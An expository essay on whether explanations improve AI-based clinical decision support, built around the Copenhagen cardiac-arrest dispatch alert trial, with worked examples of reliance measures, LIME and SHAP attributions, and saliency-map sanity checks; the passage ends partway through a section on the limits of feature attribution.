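# When explanations add value to clinical decision support: feasibility, validation, urgency and the role of the algorithm

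## What an explanation is, and what it would mean for one to help

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that gives a clinician information, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. Most doctors use one every day in their prescribing program. For example, when a doctor enters an antibiotic for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner, the program displays a warning that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The program found the pair in a table of known interactions, and the doctor can look up the entry.

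Many newer systems have no such table. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a conventional CDSS, which matches the patient to an existing knowledge base, from an AI-based one, which applies a model that developers trained on data from earlier patients. Suppose an AI-based system uses perhaps two hundred laboratory values and vital signs to calculate a 31% risk that a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within twelve hours. The doctor sees this figure on the screen and has to decide whether to start treatment. Would it help the doctor decide to know why the figure is 31% and not 5%?

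Researchers disagree about whether clinical decision support systems should explain their outputs. In 2020, Amann and colleagues concluded that leaving out explanations threatens core ethical values in medicine. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, examined one real system, an alert for cardiac arrest in emergency calls, and concluded that no general answer exists. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024) systematically reviewed the reasons on each side in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* and still describe the ethical debate as unsettled. Some of the disagreement comes from loose vocabulary, but more of it probably comes from not specifying what the explanation should improve and compared with what.

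### Models and explanations

A black-box model is one whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies the term both to calculations too complicated for a human to understand and to proprietary models. These are different problems. A vendor's secret scoring rule might be only ten lines long, so publishing it would be enough, but publishing the millions of numbers that a deep neural network may contain would not help a doctor understand it.

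An interpretable model is simple enough for its intended user to follow directly. A pneumonia score that gives one point each for confusion, fast breathing, low blood pressure and age 65 or over is interpretable to any doctor. The 2022 analysis by Amann and colleagues also lists regression models and decision trees as interpretable, provided they are small.

A post hoc explanation comes from a second method, run after the black-box model has given its output. It might highlight the inputs that counted most toward the 31%. This method often only approximates the model, so it can misdescribe the calculation even when the prediction is correct. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what caused the output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants developers to build interpretable models from the start instead.

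Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the whole model, for example by showing that blood pressure and breathing rate carry the most weight across all patients. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as this patient's 31%, which might be due mostly to a drop in blood pressure since noon. Amann and colleagues (2020) compare having only a global explanation to laboratory testing. Chemists know the general reactions behind a blood test, but nobody can explain an individual result, and doctors use the results anyway. This seems a fair argument against requiring local explanations for all medical uses, though Amann and colleagues also argue that some riskier uses will need them.

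Writers use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" differently. Many treat them as synonyms, while the 2022 analysis reserves "explainable" for post hoc methods. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022), an article on fairness in allocating medical resources, ties explainability to knowing the causal relationships in the model. From here on, "explanation" means any information about how the system reached its output, other than the output itself and the system's overall accuracy. This includes the readable pneumonia score and the post hoc highlight, but not a notice that the model is right 86% of the time.

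### What an explanation might be for

The purpose that gets the most attention is improving the immediate decision. A doctor who finds the 31% surprising can check whether the inputs behind it make clinical sense for this patient. In 2020, Amann and colleagues expected this to work mostly for systematic errors, where the model goes wrong in a recognisable way (for example, on a group of patients missing from its training data). Random errors are much harder to recognise this way.

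Developers can also use explanations to find faults in a model before any patient depends on it. The same paper describes a model from Mount Sinai hospital that separated high-risk from low-risk patients very well on X-ray images but did badly everywhere else. It had picked up traces of the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its intensive care patients. An explanation that highlighted those traces could have exposed the fault early. Engineers have time and technical training, so the explanations they use can be far more complicated than anything a doctor on a night shift could use.

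Patients may also want reasons, to give informed consent or to weigh treatments against their own priorities, and they depend on a clinician who can put those reasons into ordinary language. For an audit, a hospital, regulator or court may need to reconstruct months later how a recommendation came about, or check whether a system treats some groups of patients worse than others.

An explanation can serve one purpose and fail another. A patient who learns that her score is high mainly because of her age has been given a reason, but her treatment may not change. An explanation that has no effect on a clinical decision could still save engineers a year of work. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, make the related point that faithfulness, users' comprehension and benefit to patients are different properties, and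 that showing one does not establish the others.

### Trust and reliance

A common argument for explanations is that they will make clinicians trust the system more. Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is behaviour, namely how far the clinician's decision moves toward the advice. Either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but follows the advice because it seems the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser and still overrule them on a particular point.

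For numerical estimates, researchers measure reliance as weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates a pregnancy at 30 weeks, sees the system's estimate of 34 and settles on 33, she has moved three of the four weeks towards the system's estimate, so her weight on advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she kept her first estimate, and 1 means she fully adopted the system's.

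A high weight is desirable only if the advice was better than her own estimate. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgement and not following it when it is worse. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measure this by checking whether clinicians relied on the model in the cases where it was more accurate than they were. Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute, since users can express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies. So if a hospital reports that its doctors trust an alert more since it began to show reasons, they may or may not be following it in the right cases.

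### The added value of an explanation

The added value of an explanation is the difference between decisions made with the system and its explanation and those made with the same system without the explanation. Comparing the explained system with no system combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation, and the prediction usually accounts for most of the total. Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and an explanation. The estimate and explanation together reduced the error by about nine days, but the explanation accounted for 1.4 days of that reduction, which was not statistically significant.

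Stan and colleagues likewise ask researchers to compare people with and without explanations while holding the predictions constant. One way is to reveal the prediction and its explanation in separate stages, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) does. However, staging also gives people practice and a second look. Assigning the explanation at random avoids this problem.

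Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, formally define this comparison as the expected score of people's decisions with the explanation minus the expected score without it, with everything else the same. The result can be negative. They also prove that an ideal reasoner who had the patient's data and the prediction, and who knew how both relate to the disease, would gain nothing from an explanation. The explanation is computed from the data and the prediction, so it contains no further information about the patient. It can help only because real people do not extract everything from the data in front of them. For example, it may get a doctor to notice a falling platelet count that has been on the chart all day. How much this helps will depend on the doctor and on how busy the day is.

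For right-or-wrong decisions the added value comes down to simple arithmetic. Let the doctor answer first, then see the advice, then give a final answer. Where doctor and system already agree and the answer stands, nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the system or on herself, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. Everything turns on the disagreements, and two rates describe them. The adoption rate is how often the doctor switches to the system's answer when only the system is right. The holding rate is how often she keeps her own answer when only she is right. (Schemmer and colleagues call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.) Then:

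change in correct decisions = (cases where only the system is right × change in adoption rate) + (cases where only the clinician is right × change in holding rate)

In an invented example with 1,000 cases, doctors who see no explanation adopt the system's correct advice 60% of the time and keep their own correct answers 70% of the time. With an explanation, they adopt correct advice 70% of the time but keep their own correct answers 50% of the time.

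| Who is right at first | Cases | Final decisions right, no explanation | Final decisions right, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 670 | 670 | 670 |
| Only the system | 180 | 108 | 126 |
| Only the clinician | 80 | 56 | 40 |
| Neither | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 834 | 836 |

The number of correct decisions rises by only two, because doctors accept 18 more pieces of good advice but abandon 16 more correct judgements of their own. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would miss this large change in how its doctors behave. Doctors alone would get 750 cases right and the system alone 850, so either version improves on the unaided doctor but does not outperform the system.

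The example also shows that an explanation can score well just by being persuasive. Suppose it makes doctors 10 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, good or bad. They gain 18 correct decisions by following good advice and lose 8 by following bad advice, a net gain of 10, even though they are no better at telling good advice from bad. Such an explanation produces a net gain whenever the system is right more often than the doctor in the cases where they disagree.

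Experiments have found something similar. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But their effect on whether participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as a better ability to tell the two apart. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) comes closer to the invented example. Participants whose explanations included similar cases adopted correct advice more often than those who saw only the important features, but kept their own correct answers less often than those who saw no explanation. The margins of error were wide.

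Schemmer and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They asked 200 people online to spot fake hotel reviews and gave half of them advice with the influential words highlighted. The adoption rate rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, while the holding rate barely changed, from 71.9% to 69.5%. In the invented hospital, shifts of that size would mean about 15 more correct decisions. But the rise in adoption was only just significant, and the participants were lay people judging hotel reviews. Most of this research has a similar limitation, since 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

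The formula assumes that joint answers do not change, so the 670 stay right and the 70 stay wrong. In practice, an explanation may change them. A highlighted patch on an X-ray might prompt a radiologist to look again and find a fracture that both she and the system had missed. Five such corrections among the 70 would outweigh the whole net gain in the table. An explanation that looks implausible could also lead a doctor to abandon a correct answer that the system shared. If that happened in 1% of the 670 cases, nearly seven correct answers would be lost. On many wards the alert comes before the doctor has formed a view, so nobody can calculate the two rates, but it is still possible to compare total correct decisions with and without the explanation.

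Counting decisions also treats every error as equally bad. Guo and colleagues assign values to the outcomes instead. In their biopsy example, a biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a needless one scores 0, and doing no biopsy scores a fixed amount in between, say 0.3. The best policy is to do a biopsy whenever the probability of disease exceeds 0.3, so an explanation that moves a doctor's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 adds no value, because she would have done the biopsy anyway. Weighting the outcomes could also reverse the conclusion about the invented example. If the 16 abandoned judgements were missed cancers and the 18 gains were unnecessary scans avoided, few people would want the explanation.

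Whether the two rates rise or fall in a real hospital depends on questions similar to those Amann and colleagues drew from their case in 2022. Can anyone produce an explanation that reflects what the model computed? How well have researchers validated the explanation and the underlying system? How long can the patient wait while someone reads the explanation? Does the algorithm inform the clinician's decision, drive it by leaving little real choice, or determine it with no human involved? Who is the user?

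## The cardiac arrest alert in Copenhagen and the questions drawn from it

When someone's heart stops outside a hospital, survival depends heavily on whoever is nearby. Every minute without chest compressions lowers the chance of resuscitation, and after 15 minutes survival is unlikely. In Copenhagen, a bystander who dials 112 reaches a dispatcher, usually a nurse and sometimes a paramedic, who can talk the caller through compressions while the ambulance is coming. But the dispatcher first has to recognize the cardiac arrest from the caller's description. Cardiac arrests account for fewer than one in a hundred calls, and dispatchers miss about a quarter of them.

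One reason is that many of these patients still seem to be breathing. Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues (2024) reviewed 62 studies in *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* and found that the most commonly reported obstacle was agonal breathing, gasping that occurs in 30% to 60% of cases. Callers describe it as snoring or weak breathing, and dispatchers often take it for normal breathing.

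### How the alert works

A team led by Stig Nikolaj Blomberg at Copenhagen's emergency medical services worked with a start-up company on a system to recognize more cardiac arrests during emergency calls. The company trained and tested it on recordings from 2014. As Hildt (2025) describes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a neural network turns the conversation into text, and a second model classifies the call from that text. The system recalculates the probability of cardiac arrest every second from everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far. When the probability passes a preset threshold, a prominent alert appears on the dispatcher's main screen.

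The alert gives neither the probability nor a reason. Suppose a caller mentions early on that her father is snoring, and the alert appears half a minute later. The dispatcher cannot tell whether the snoring, something else, or a transcription error triggered it.

Accounts differ on what the dispatcher should do after an alert. In the randomised trial described below, dispatchers could ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle staffed by a physician. Amann and colleagues describe a protocol in which the dispatcher asks again whether the patient is conscious and breathing before deciding. This protocol lets the dispatcher check the alert against the patient's condition without knowing anything about the algorithm.

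In the first published test, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran the model retrospectively on 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 were cardiac arrests (*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*). Its sensitivity, the share of arrests it detected, was 84.1%, against 72.5% for the dispatchers who had taken the calls. It was also faster, with a median of 44 seconds against 54. Its specificity, the share of other calls it did not flag, was slightly lower, at 97.3% against 98.8%.

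That small difference in specificity matters because almost all calls are about something other than cardiac arrest. On these figures, the model would have found about 106 more arrests than the dispatchers did and raised about 1,600 more false alarms. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was 20.9%, compared with 33.0% for the dispatchers' suspicions.

### The randomised trial

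A model that beats dispatchers on recordings may still not help them during a live call. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested this on calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The model flagged a possible arrest in 5,242 eligible calls, which were randomly assigned to either show the alert on the dispatcher's screen or keep it hidden. The researchers then checked these calls against the Danish cardiac arrest registry and removed 4,588, mostly because there had been no arrest, but also for other reasons, such as someone having started compressions before phoning. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

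| Outcome | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | .15 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes | .90 |
| Dispatcher began compression instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | .47 |
| Average time to those instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes | .82 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the alerts saved no time. Yet the model worked about as well as it had on the old recordings. Overloaded servers kept it from processing a quarter of the calls in the period. Across the 169,049 calls it did process, its sensitivity was higher than the dispatchers' (85.0% against 77.5%), but its specificity was lower (97.4% against 99.6%), as was its positive predictive value (17.8% against 55.8%).

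Blomberg and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups. They would have recognised 54 more arrests and made 1,519 more emergency ambulance dispatches, an increase of 2.7% in dispatches. That is about 28 extra dispatches for each additional arrest recognised, which many people would accept for a condition that kills within minutes. The increase is small because nearly two thirds of the false alerts concerned calls that had received a full emergency response anyway. However, the 2.7% counts only ambulances, and a suspected cardiac arrest also takes up a physician's time.

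### Two versions of the same system

An interdisciplinary group asked, among other questions, why a more sensitive model made so little difference. It used Z-Inspection, a procedure for judging whether an AI system is trustworthy, which Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) describe in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*. A team of clinicians, engineers, lawyers, philosophers and others first checks its members for conflicts of interest and agrees on what to assess. It then works through scenarios of the system in use and lists the ethical, technical and legal problems in its own words. The team matches each problem to the principles in a European Commission expert group's 2019 guidelines, checks the claims made for the system, and finally makes recommendations.

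Zicari and colleagues call the Copenhagen exercise a self-assessment. Independent experts carried it out jointly with the system's main stakeholder. Copenhagen had already put the system into production in autumn 2020, a few months before the trial results appeared.

Amann and colleagues based their 2022 analysis on four online workshops from this assessment, with 23, 29, 23 and 8 participants. Two co-authors, Blomberg and Helle Collatz Christensen, had initiated the technology, a role disclosed in the paper, and were also listed first and second on the trial paper. They knew the system better than anyone else at the workshops, but they also had some stake in the answer, because if dispatchers ignored a good model for lack of explanations, the model could stay and only its presentation would need work.

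The group identified the lack of explanations as an ethical issue and a possible reason for dispatchers' poor compliance. The paper then compares two possible futures for the system, one where it stays a black box and one where developers add explanations, in terms of technology, human factors and the system's role. The second is hypothetical, because the paper reports no working version with explanations.

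From a technological perspective, the black box can be justified only by its performance, preferably shown in randomised trials. Dispatchers could not tell when a prediction was wrong, so developers would need to make sure beforehand that the model works for every Danish dialect and accent, including those of minorities. If they could not, the system should at least detect speech that it handles poorly, warn the dispatcher and withhold its prediction.

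The version with explanations could highlight the words that contributed most to the alert. One way to do this is LIME, which approximates a black-box model with a simpler, readable one. The dispatcher might notice a phrase she had dismissed earlier in the call, or see that the alert rests on medically irrelevant words. But the model is proprietary, so more specialised methods would need the vendor's cooperation. Someone would also have to validate the explanations separately, and experts disagree on which method is best.

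A trial of the black-box system can only show a benefit if dispatchers act on its alerts, but before the trial they have little evidence that they should. If they hold back, the trial fails and the evidence is still missing. Amann and colleagues propose working with dispatchers to develop a course on how the system works, what its accuracy figures mean in practice and how to handle an alert. They think it reasonable to assume that explanations would also make dispatchers more confident, if the explanations are accurate and can be understood at a glance. Dispatchers would need training for the version with explanations too, so that they do not misread the highlighted words during a call.

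The third comparison concerns the system's role. If the alert came with explanations, the dispatcher could weigh it against her own judgment, as she would a colleague's second opinion. The paper argues that without explanations she can only obey or ignore the alert, so the algorithm drives her decision instead of supporting it.

### The conclusion and its five questions

Amann and colleagues say that if sound, well-validated and easily grasped explanations were readily available for a black-box system, there would be no valid argument against including them. For neural networks such explanations are hard to get, so the paper advises against both laws that would require explanations everywhere and outright bans on types of algorithm. It also warns developers not to treat an explanation as an excuse to skip clinical validation. Otherwise everything depends on the five questions introduced earlier.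 For the Copenhagen alert, the answers are roughly these:

- Feasibility: highlighting words is possible in principle, but limited access to the model restricts the choice of method.
- Validation: the alert has been through a randomised trial, while the explanations exist only on paper.
- Context, especially urgency: the dispatcher is in the middle of a conversation and every minute counts, so she would have to take in the explanation almost instantly.
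- Role: on paper the algorithm informs the dispatcher, who remains responsible for the decision.
- Users: only dispatchers see the alert, and they rarely have to justify their use of it to anyone else.

The last answer would be quite different for a system that recommends treatments, since a doctor may have to explain the recommendation to a patient or to colleagues from other professions.

### Was the missing explanation the problem?

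There is little evidence that a good model failed in the Copenhagen trial for lack of an explanation, although that reading sometimes appeals to people who want explanations. The trial compared unexplained alerts with no alerts, so it did not measure what an explanation would add. Amann and colleagues call lack of trust only a "possible cause", and Hildt, who also took part in the Z-Inspection assessment, points out that no empirical study has investigated why dispatchers did not comply. The 2022 paper's description of the workshop participants mentions no dispatchers, who would have been the obvious people to ask.

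False alerts could account for much of the behaviour. Over the 16 months, the whole dispatch centre saw about five alerts a day, of which roughly one was a real arrest. A dispatcher who learned from experience that most alerts were wrong had reasonable grounds to prefer her own impression, which was right more than half the time when she suspected an arrest. Amann and colleagues also suggest that false positives may have damaged trust. Improving the model's specificity, as Blomberg and colleagues recommend, would address this problem more directly than explanations would. Explanations would help only if the highlighted words in true alerts differed recognisably from those in false ones.

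The alert also had little room to improve recognition. The model had flagged all 654 arrests in the comparison, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these when no alert was shown. They recognised only 77.5% of all arrests, because they tended to miss the same calls as the model. So even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference the researchers had used to plan the trial's size.

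This also means the result doesn't show that the alerts had no effect. At the miss rate of the group without alerts, dispatchers would have missed about 30 of the 318 arrests in the group with alerts, but they missed 22. The alerts may have prevented about eight misses, which would be an adoption rate of about a quarter, or the difference may be due to chance. A rough calculation from the counts puts the true difference in recognition between about −2 and +7 percentage points. At the upper end, the alerts would have caught most of the arrests they could have.

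The model was also only about 20 seconds faster than the dispatchers, which left them little time to react before they would have recognised the arrest anyway. Blomberg and colleagues admit that they gave dispatchers too little training. They also admit that the same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better even when no alert appeared.

A trial with a third group, in which dispatchers see the alert together with the phrases behind it, could help to distinguish between these accounts. If missing reasons were the obstacle, dispatchers in that group should act on more of the true alerts without acting on many more of the false ones. If false alerts were the obstacle, a more specific model should help even if it shows no reasons. If dispatchers already catch nearly everything that the model catches, neither change will help much. The five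 questions come from comparing what each version of the system would require, so they apply whatever the trial shows, even if dispatchers ignored the alerts for some other reason.

### Later trials in emergency dispatch

Dispatchers sometimes heed a model that gives no reasons. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) report a trial in two Swedish regions on a different problem, where several lower-priority patients are waiting and only one ambulance is free. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button. In half of the cases, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest risk score, which came from a model using 2,367 variables. Dispatchers could click for more information about the assessment, but the main display showed only the mark, red for high confidence or orange for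 low.

When dispatchers could see the mark, they sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest score in 80.9% of cases, compared with 54.0% when they could not. Their decisions improved modestly, with the ambulance going first to the sickest patient, as judged by vital signs measured later, in 68.3% of cases with the tool and 62.5% without it (P = .047). Choosing at random would have picked the sickest patient in 55.7% of cases.

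The result is fragile, because Spangler and colleagues stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500, and they report that changing the random seed used to fill in missing data can change whether the result is statistically significant. Some dispatchers also appear to have repeated the request when the program hid the score, which weakens the trial but suggests that they wanted to see it.

The difference from Copenhagen may have little to do with explanations. The Swedish dispatchers had asked for the advice, had more time, and had to choose someone anyway, so following the tool did not mean sending an extra ambulance. Still, their behaviour shows that people will follow a complicated model with little explanation, at least when the task suits it.

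Amann and colleagues had complained that the Copenhagen alert showed no level of confidence, which left dispatchers unable to judge it. The Swedish tool showed its confidence by colour, and the colours were informative, since the marked patient was the sickest in 78.5% of high-confidence cases and 67.4% of low-confidence ones. But dispatchers followed the mark almost as often when confidence was low (80.3%) as when it was high (81.7%). A confidence level is simpler to read than an explanation, yet it had no measurable effect on when dispatchers relied on the tool.

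Other work on dispatch has mostly measured how well models perform. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched the literature up to August 2026 and found 18 studies, of which only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials were randomised. They rated the risk of bias as high in the Swedish trial and had some concerns about bias in the Copenhagen one. Their review includes a study by Blomberg and colleagues of the Copenhagen model's errors after it went into use. The model's positive predictive value was still only 17.1%, and the arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers, which are much the same things that mislead dispatchers. Highlighted words could not have helped with those calls, because no alert appeared. Neither randomised trial compared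 the same advice with and without an explanation.

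## Technical feasibility: explaining a prediction model

Explaining a prediction model is feasible if a program can compute an explanation, the explanation reflects what the model did, and a clinician can use it. Standard software can produce an explanation for most models, although many researchers don't try. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found that only 18.8% of 213 studies included any explainability. The other two conditions are harder to meet, and an explanation that software can produce may meet neither.

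### What the data, the model and the vendor allow

Amann and colleagues note that the available explanation methods depend on the type of data and model and on the prediction task. In a table of laboratory results every input has a name, so a doctor can understand "raised lactate counted most" (lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen). A single pixel of an X-ray has no such meaning, so explanations of images usually mark regions. In Copenhagen, a program could highlight the caller's words but not the tone of voice, because the classifier receives only a transcript.

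Feasibility also depends on the model. A small regression doesn't need a separate method to explain it, but a neural network does, and some methods work only with certain kinds of network.

Vendors can further restrict the choice of explanation method. Some methods only feed altered inputs into the model and record its outputs, so they work on any model that a hospital can query freely. Others need the model's internal calculations, which a vendor may refuse to share. Querying also takes computing time. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used 1,000 altered copies of an X-ray for each explanation from one such method, and computing limits kept them to at most 500 X-rays per hospital. A method that used the internals of their main network produced maps for all 14 findings in a single run.

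### Local surrogates and Shapley values

Suppose a much simplified sepsis model uses only two findings, raised lactate and low blood pressure. It gives a risk of 10% with neither finding, 18% with raised lactate alone, 16% with low blood pressure alone and 40% with both. If a patient has both, how much does each finding contribute to the 40%?

LIME explains a prediction for one patient by fitting a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the black box for data similar to that patient's. It makes altered copies of the patient's data, runs the black box on each, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. It then fits a weighted sum of the input variables to the black box's predictions and reports each variable's weight as the explanation.

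Only four copies are possible here. If the program halves a copy's weight for each finding that differs from the patient's, lactate contributes about 18.7 percentage points to the best-fitting sum and low blood pressure about 16.7. The surrogate gives this patient a risk of 38%, close to the model's 40%. But for a patient with neither finding, the surrogate gives 3% and the model gives 10%. The developer chose how quickly the weights fall, and a different choice would have changed these contributions.

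SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The program adds the findings one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order.

| Order | Raised lactate adds | Low blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 8 points (10% to 18%) | 22 points (18% to 40%) |
| Blood pressure first | 24 points (16% to 40%) | 6 points (10% to 16%) |
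| Average | 16 points | 14 points |

The two averages add up to 30 points, the difference between 10% and 40%. This probably explains some of SHAP's appeal, but the sum doesn't show how the model combines the findings. If the two findings acted separately, the risk with both present would be only 24%. The other 16 points appear only when both are present, and SHAP splits them equally between the findings. A second model that gave 26% for lactate alone, 24% for low blood pressure alone and 40% for both would have no interaction, yet its SHAP contributions would also be 16 and 14 points.

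This could matter on a ward. Suppose the alert threshold is 20% and the doctor learns that the laboratory mixed up the lactate sample. If she subtracts lactate's 16 points from 40%, she gets 24%, which is still above the threshold. But the model predicts 16% for low blood pressure alone, so there should be no alert.

The contributions also do not identify causes. A drug that raises the patient's blood pressure would lower the model's output to 18%, but the patient would still have the infection. Stan and colleagues likewise point out that an attribution identifies a contribution to the output, which need not be a causal mechanism or something worth treating.

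A real model with 200 inputs has far too many combinations to try, so programs estimate the averages from a sample. Most models also cannot accept a missing value, so SHAP usually fills the gap with values from a reference group. The contributions then depend partly on whom the developer put in that group. For example, a lactate level that is high compared with those of healthy volunteers may be ordinary among intensive care patients.

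### Heatmaps, counterfactuals and prototypes

For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap (or saliency map), which colours the regions that most influenced the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

Grad-CAM, a common method in radiology, works on larger regions. Chapagai and colleagues applied it to DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, which detects patterns by passing small filters over an image. Near the end of its calculation, the network reduces the X-ray to a grid of 10 by 10 cells and records how strongly each of 1,024 learned patterns appears in each cell. For a given finding, such as an enlarged heart, Grad-CAM calculates how much each pattern would raise the finding's score, weights the patterns by that amount, adds them up in each cell, and discards negative totals.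 It then stretches the grid over the X-ray. Each cell covers a tenth of the image's width, so the map cannot trace the edge of a small nodule.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For the sepsis patient, one counterfactual is that if the lactate had been normal, the risk would have been 16% and there would have been no alert. This is true of the model, and it avoids the subtraction error above. Amann and colleagues point out that counterfactuals resemble the contrasts people use when explaining things to each other, but that useful ones can be difficult and resource-intensive to find. Normal blood pressure would also have prevented the alert, so someone has to decide which counterfactual to show. A search can also return useless answers, such as that a 78-year-old would have had a lower risk at 40.

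Prototype explanations compare a new case with similar examples. A program can retrieve earlier patients whom the model treats as similar, or developers can build the comparison into the model, so that its prediction depends on how closely parts of the new image match stored examples. The built-in method shows examples that the model used to calculate its prediction. Even so, a radiologist may not be able to tell whether two images match because of the lung tissue or because the same machine took them.

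### Does the explanation depend on the model?

A heatmap can look convincing even when it depends little on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects the model should change a great deal.

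Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when parts of the network were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values along the way, stayed the same however much of the network was random, as did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods. Some other maps kept the outline of a bird from the original photograph even though their positive and negative values no longer matched those from the trained network. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures much like some heatmaps, yet people see the outline of the object and assume that the network used it.

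In a second test they shuffled the training labels, so that the networks could only memorise them. Maps from guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. If the same happened with CT scans and shuffled diagnoses, a heatmap could look medically sensible even though the model had learned no real relationship between scans and diagnoses.

Similar failures have occurred with medical images. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight heatmap methods on two datasets. Five failed the weight-randomisation test on one dataset and two on the other. All eight failed at least one of the study's criteria.

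The different counts fit the objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the results depend on the images and the task. The researchers combined several objects in one picture and trained networks to classify only one of them. A faithful map had to pick out that object, and guided backpropagation passed this test. So it seems wrong to label a method faithful or unfaithful in general. Developers need to run the test on their own model and kind of image.

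Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the learned weights. Such a map could still misdescribe the calculation.

### When two methods give different answers

Another way to check an explanation is to compute a second one by a different method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-one said they had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They cared less about exact values than about whether the methods picked the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order and showed each one shifting the prediction in the same direction.

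Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four non-clinical datasets of criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. The methods disagreed severely on text, with most pairs agreeing on both word and rank less than 10% of the time for the 11 most important words in a news article. For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well (a rank correlation of 0.90) when both worked on patches of neighbouring pixels, but two gradient methods that worked on single pixels had almost no correlation (0.001). Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they dealt with such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know.

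Explanation methods also agreed only partly on chest X-rays. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each method's highlighting concentrated on the chest. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP ranked the X-rays similarly on this measure (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), while LIME was the outlier. For a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a set of patches, LIME and SHAP were fairly close (0.51 to 0.61) and Grad-CAM was the outlier. A hospital that swapped one network for the other might also have to reconsider its explanation method.

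Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. For the sepsis patient, LIME attributed 18.7 points of risk to lactate and SHAP attributed 16, while removing lactate lowers the risk by 24 points. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The screen will probably show only "lactate" and a number, so the doctor can't tell what the number measures.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model, so their explanations would still need to be checked against it.

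### What feature attributions cannot tell

Some failures of explanation methods follow from their mathematics. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a class of methods, including SHAP, cannot reliably show whether a prediction would rise or fall if an input changed slightly.

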